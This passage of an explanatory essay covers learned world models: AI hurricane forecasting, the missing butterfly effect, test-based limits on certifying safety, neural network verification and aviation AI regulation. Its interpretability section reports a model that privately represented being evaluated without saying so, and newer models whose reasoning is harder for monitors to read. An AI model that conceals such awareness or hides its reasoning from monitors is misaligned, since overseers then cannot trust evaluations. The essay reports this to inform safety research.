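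Google DeepMind reduced this problem by changing the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a network trained on global analyses and a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms. Five days ahead, its average error in a storm's position was 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physical ensemble. It also forecast wind speed with smaller errors than HAFS, a detailed physical model that the United States built for hurricanes, although the network's input was far coarser.

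Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center started using DeepMind's model during the 2025 Atlantic season. *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025) reports that James Franklin, a former branch chief there, found that it beat all the other models on both storm position and strength over the season. In a preliminary comparison by Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami, the DeepMind model's five-day position error averaged about 305 km, compared with 665 km for the main US physical model. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) notes that this comparison left out ECMWF's model, which has historically been very accurate on cyclone tracks.

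In October 2026, National Hurricane Center forecasters relied on DeepMind's learned model for Hurricane Isaias even when physical models disagreed with it. The physical models first predicted a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted one to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore, as KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports. In KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, the center's director, Michael Brennan, said forecasters chose the learned model because learned models had a good record and were consistent from one run to the next. One storm is weak evidence, and the forecasters still see problems. Dan Brown, the center's head of operations, said that individual models can "wildly flip" between runs, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call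 the shots* (2026). McNoldy told KJZZ that it is uncomfortable not to know why a model gets the right answer.

The center blends several models, and Alet and colleagues tested the effect of adding their learned model. Adding it to the blend for position reduced the error by 28% on average. For wind speed the reduction was 6%, and at long lead times the existing blend was better than the new model alone. Blending helps because the learned model's errors are only weakly correlated with those of the physical models. A center that replaced its physical models with several learned ones would probably lose some of this benefit, since Zhang and colleagues found that learned models tend to make mistakes on the same records.

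### The missing butterfly effect

A model can forecast the weather accurately without changing in the way the atmosphere does. In the atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow very quickly and spread to larger scales. Each tenfold improvement in the precision of today's measurements therefore extends a forecast by less than the one before, and no measurement could extend it past a certain limit. Physical models reproduce this behavior, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, confirmed earlier findings that learned models do not. Small disturbances do grow in learned models, but at the same steady rate whatever their size.

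The same researchers also swapped the inputs and outputs in the usual training data, and trained networks to work out yesterday's weather from today's. Such a network remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for the ordinary version. This ought to be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere, as stirring spreads milk through coffee. Running the physical equations backwards has to recreate those differences, so even the smallest errors grow rapidly and the calculation fails.

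Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both faults to the training data, which leaves out small and fast processes. They tested this in Lorenz 96, a simple set of equations in which 8 slow quantities interact with 256 fast ones. They trained 12 networks of identical design, varying only the data and whether the network predicted forward or backward in time. Networks trained on only the slow quantities, at widely spaced times, behaved like learned weather models. They forecast well, also worked backward in time, and showed no butterfly effect. When a network was trained on all the quantities at every step, its errors grew much as they do in the true equations and its backward runs blew up, but its forecasts of the slow quantities were about seven times worse.

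Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. Its developers released four networks, which step forward by 24 hours, 6 hours, 3 hours or 1 hour. Disturbances grow slowly in the 24-hour network, and its forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days. In the 1-hour network they grow rapidly, much as in a physical model, and forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days. Part of that drop may simply be because the 1-hour network must run 24 times to cover a day, and each run can add a new error. The 1-hour network also produced small-scale detail that hardly exists in ERA5, so the rapid growth of disturbances may not all be realistic.

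The proposed explanation is that a network trained on coarse data learns the average effect of small processes on large ones. It doesn't represent the small processes themselves, so errors in them can't grow and spoil the forecast. Its input isn't a full state in the strict sense, because it omits facts that affect the future. But nobody can measure every gust, and for forecasts a few days ahead, the average effect is apparently more useful than a detailed simulation that soon becomes inaccurate.

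### Skill without physical fidelity

Like the network that predicted orbits without Newton's law of gravitation, these models forecast well without reproducing some of the physics. In a real cyclone, the inward push of air pressure nearly balances the outward effects of rotation. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, even for the networks trained on the full data, which forecast strength fairly well. By contrast, in tests by Chalumeau and colleagues, FGN and GenCast made the winds too weak but kept nearly the right relationship between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis. Reproducing the physics doesn't guarantee good forecasts either, since the physical ensemble was overconfident about heat records.

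For someone who only wants to know where a hurricane will go, a forecast's accuracy matters more than the physics missing from the model. The missing physics becomes important when, for example, a government uses the model to estimate how much a new satellite would improve forecasts. In a learned model without the butterfly effect, each tenfold reduction in the starting error would appear to extend the forecast by the same number of days, without limit. The model would therefore overstate the value of very precise measurements, even if its daily forecasts were excellent.

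Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature, in a single year, so it is unclear whether learned ensembles also do better on record cold, wind or rain. Their test also doesn't separate translocation from true extrapolation. To do that, they suggest removing extreme events from the training data and retraining, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet. Until someone does this with an ensemble such as WeatherNext 2, its good record on local extremes is only weak evidence of how well it would forecast a storm or heatwave stronger than any in its training data worldwide.

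Climate projections raise the same problem over a longer period. Researchers are training networks to imitate decades-long climate model runs, often on data even coarser than ERA5, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues expect the missing physics to matter most for these projections. A warming climate will also produce conditions that are absent from past data. Forecasters can check a five-day forecast within a week and adjust how far they trust the model, but nobody can check a projection of the 2080s in time to do the same.

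## Can either kind be checked well enough to certify?

Certifying a system means formally confirming that it meets the safety rules for its intended use. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of five-day forecasts with the weather that followed, but an aviation regulator has to decide whether a system is safe before it carries any passengers. The evidence can come from testing the system, proving something about it mathematically or understanding how it works inside.

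### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails λ times per hour on average, this rate never changes, and the failures are independent. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is then e^(−λn). After such a run, engineers can rule out any failure rate that would have given the run less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

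e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if a system runs for n hours without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 3/n per hour. To bring that limit down to one failure in a billion hours, they would need about three billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years to log them. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

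In aviation, the official guidance to the European rule CS 25.1309, which has an American counterpart, applies this target to each *failure condition* that could be catastrophic, such as the loss of all flight controls, rather than to the whole aircraft. Regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, of which aircraft systems caused about a tenth. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance of one accident per 10 million hours equally among them.

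Instead of testing a new airliner for three billion hours, engineers measure how often individual hardware parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination of failures would occur. For software, regulators accept a strict development process instead of a measured failure rate. The usual standard, DO-178C, has 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic, but it does not give a failure probability for software that meets them. So even for ordinary code, nobody has directly demonstrated the one-in-a-billion figure, and confidence in it rests on the development process and a good record in service.

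Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini explained in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) why a good record alone is not enough. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate and sees it run for n hours without failing can justify only about even odds that it will run for another n hours without failing.

The numbers are more manageable for cars. To show that its cars beat the American rate of one road death per 80 million miles, a company would have to drive about 240 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet has driven farther than that. But a company can collect that many miles only by putting the cars on public roads before it has shown they beat that rate, and the calculation assumes that neither the software nor the roads change during that time.

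Simulation is much faster. If 10,000 computers each ran a simulator at 1,000 times real speed, they would cover three billion hours in under two weeks. But this would measure how the system performs in the simulator, which is itself an explicit model and can be wrong about the world. More hours of the same kind of testing also don't help with unfamiliar inputs. Even the chess network with the best record in ordinary games usually failed against an opponent that searched for its mistakes.

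### What a proof about a network establishes

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs. In neural network verification, engineers specify a set of inputs and a property that the output must have for all of them. A program then either proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time.

Most of the networks that these programs handle consist of units that compute a weighted sum and replace any negative result with zero. A very small example, with an input x between 0 and 2, might produce the braking command

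y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

Suppose the command must never exceed 1.5. Bounding the two terms separately is quick. The first lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so y must lie between −1 and 2. Because that range includes values above 1.5, the verifier splits the inputs at x = 1, where the second unit becomes active. Below that point, the second term is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. Above it, y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The command therefore never exceeds 1, so the property holds.

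Each unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. A practical verifier therefore has to rule out most of them in large groups.

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its designers wrote a model of how two aircraft might move, and a computer used it to calculate the best advice for each situation. The advice could be a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The table of advice took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate it in about 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 units of the kind just described.

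Katz, Barrett and colleagues verified some properties of these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), including that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They defined this situation exactly: the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead and on a nearly opposite heading, with both aircraft flying fast. Their program proved this property for all 42 networks they tried, in about eight hours altogether. It ran out of time on another property, and for a third it found a situation where the network gave the wrong advice.

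The proof about approaching aircraft does not cover one that is 1,900 feet away. It also doesn't show that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision, because proving that would also require a written model of flight. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later found inputs that violated the proved properties of some image networks, because rounding makes the computer's arithmetic slightly different from the mathematics in the proof.

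Verification programs have improved a great deal since 2017. By 2025, the developers of α,β-CROWN, which had repeatedly won the field's annual competition, reported that it could handle some image networks with millions of parameters. For such networks, the programs usually try to prove that no tiny change to the pixels of a given photograph will change the label. A proof of this kind is useful against tampering, but it covers only close copies of the photographs that engineers chose. Engineers can't prove that the network recognises every pedestrian, because they have no definition of a pedestrian in pixels.

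Large language models have thousands of times as many parameters, and it is even harder to say what a proof about them should establish. A draft specification from the standards bodies ISO/IEC recommends using formal methods for AI to complement testing, not replace it.

### Proofs about written models and code

The formula for a car's stopping distance holds for every speed because the algebra treats the speed as a symbol. A proof that uses the formula gets no harder when the range of speeds widens. Likewise, the proof for the counter on five cells gets no harder for longer walks.

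Larger programs take far more work to prove correct, but engineers can divide it up. The HACMS research programme used seL4, an operating-system core with about 8,700 lines of C code. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report that proving it correct took about 11 person-years, on top of about nine spent on methods and tools. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered another 144. The proof covers every input and every order of requests, but it assumes that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written low-level code work properly.

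seL4 could be verified because people can state the purpose of every function in it, so they can prove a small claim about each function and use it in the proof of the next. The individual numbers in a network have no stated purpose, so a verifier usually has to deal with all of them together. This is a more basic obstacle than the network's size, and faster computers alone won't remove it.

Engineers still have to measure how well a written model fits the world, and the rule of three applies there too. If a car's brakes reach 6 m/s² in all 3,000 measured stops, they might still fall short about once in 1,000 stops. But engineers can test the brakes separately, on ice and in the wet, without testing the whole car in every kind of traffic.

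A separate learned model is also a network, so proofs about it have the same limits as proofs about ACAS Xu. But its outputs are predictions, which gives engineers more properties to prove. For instance, they could require that the predicted speed never rises on a level road while the brakes are on. When the world model is implicit, the network outputs only actions, so any property of the world model has to be stated in terms of internal activity that people don't fully understand.

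### Interpretability as a source of assurance

If people understood a network's internal mechanisms completely, they could reason about it much as they reason about code. Anthropic's interpretability team worked towards that understanding for years, but a complete account has proved difficult to achieve. The team now concentrates on safety research that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better, and some of Anthropic's monitors on its deployed models are already based on them. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

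The change came partly because people can learn less from what models write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The need to examine models' internals is therefore growing before the methods are ready. Smith writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering by December 2025.

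One of the text tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a description in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry information about the numbers.

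Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this tool helped its researchers detect cases in which the model represented that it was being evaluated but did not say so. They confirmed such findings with independent methods. Confirmation matters because the tool's training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable. A description could include a false statement as long as the second copy could still reconstruct the numbers. Unlike probes, the tool doesn't require researchers to choose in advance which fact to look for, but it doesn't show by itself whether the model uses the information.

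Some researchers are more optimistic about a full account. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire used modern AI to help examine a random sample of 500 units in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He estimated that about 70% of them have a single main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's units, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. But if the same proportion held across all 307,200 units in the model, about 92,000 would lack a single main meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that even a unit with a clear meaning could contribute to something quite different in combination with others, which makes it hard to guarantee that an account is complete.

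A monitor can be useful without a complete account, but engineers also need evidence that it is reliable. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a monitor that reads its internal activity misses one in 1,000 of those failures. Together they would meet the one-in-a-billion target. Engineers could confirm the first figure with three million failure-free hours. To confirm the second, they would have to see the monitor catch about 3,000 failures in a row. At one failure per million hours, that would take three billion hours. They could provoke failures artificially, but they would need a reason to believe that the artificial failures resemble the real ones.

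### What regulators ask of learned components

Aviation's software rules are designed for software written by people. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that developers must connect every function to a documented requirement and test that the software meets it. A learned network has no separate line of code for each requirement. The DO-178C standard also requires tests that exercise the decisions in the code, but the program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so a few tests could exercise all of that code and reveal almost nothing about the learned numbers.

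The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes visual traffic-detection systems, to develop *learning assurance*, which adds checks on the data and the training. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, going down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* (2021) describes a W-shaped process, which adds steps for preparing the data, training the network and verifying the result. Engineers then verify the network again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, since the installed version may behave differently.

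In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out the evidence it expects from applicants. They have to state what the system is for and define its *operational domain*, the conditions in which people may use it. They also have to show that the training data represent those conditions, that the network performs well on new data from them, and that it still works under disturbances. The evidence should cover abnormal and borderline conditions. After approval, the operator has to watch for declining performance and for changes in the incoming data.

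The amount of evidence needed for certification depends on how much people rely on the system. EASA proposes that an AI tool may not need qualification if something independent fully checks its output. This favours pairing a network with a checker, as Sha and Kambhampati recommend, but only where a full check is possible.

EASA also classifies AI systems by the role humans play. At Level 1 the system assists people, at Level 2 it can act under their oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA's existing guidance on machine learning covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA published a draft that extends the guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning.

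None of this guidance is binding yet. EASA's first formal proposal for detailed specifications, from November 2025, covers only Levels 1 and 2 and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The rules are therefore least developed for systems that act without a person who could correct them. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that a second proposal, which is meant to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, was still to come in September 2026.

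Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have been drafting a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. It initially covers networks that finish learning before installation. These are much easier to certify because the version in service is the one that engineers tested.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification for AI in road vehicles. It supplements one standard on faults in electronics and software, and another on hazards that arise when everything works as designed, such as a camera failing to pick out a pedestrian in low sun. Manufacturers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data to meet those requirements, and keep monitoring the component after release. They must also write an *assurance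 argument*, which links each safety claim to its evidence. The specification does not set a universal failure rate.

The EU's AI Act adds little directly for cars, aircraft and trains, because it leaves the detailed requirements mainly to the laws for each sector, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains.

EASA asks applicants about a system's purpose, data, performance and human role, but not whether the network contains a coherent world model. A network with a patchwork of special rules could pass if it worked well enough throughout its operational domain. This standard is reasonable for a narrow task, such as detecting other aircraft in daylight, where engineers can describe the conditions and sample them thoroughly. It is harder to defend for a system operating on city streets, where the domain includes situations that nobody has listed.

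### The cost of staying certified

Approval applies to a particular version of a system. If engineers change a line of verified code, a proof checker can identify which parts of the proof no longer hold so that they can repair them. Retraining a network may change any of its parameters, so the old version's failure-free hours count towards the new one only if there is a good argument that the new one is no worse. Keeping the learned model separate from the controller reduces this problem somewhat, because engineers can first retest the model's predictions alone, but they still have to test the controller that uses them.

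| | Written model | Separate learned model | Implicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only what people know how to describe | Whatever the data contain and the training rewards it for predicting | Whatever helps the network with its task, which may be only part of the state |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Correct wherever its assumptions hold, but possibly badly wrong elsewhere | Often good near the training data, worse for unusual actions and long forecasts | Anything from good to very poor, often without warning |
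| Checkability | Proofs can cover every input, but only measurement can show that the model fits the world | Engineers can compare predictions with events; proofs cover small networks or narrow sets of inputs | Tests show only behaviour; probes and text tools give partial evidence about the inside |
| Fault-finding | Easy for a wrong rule or number, hard for an omission | Easy to notice a wrong prediction, hard to explain it | Hard to tell whether the model or its use is at fault |
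| Upkeep | Experts revise the rules and repair the affected proofs | Engineers retrain the model, then retest it and the controller | Engineers retrain and retest the whole system |
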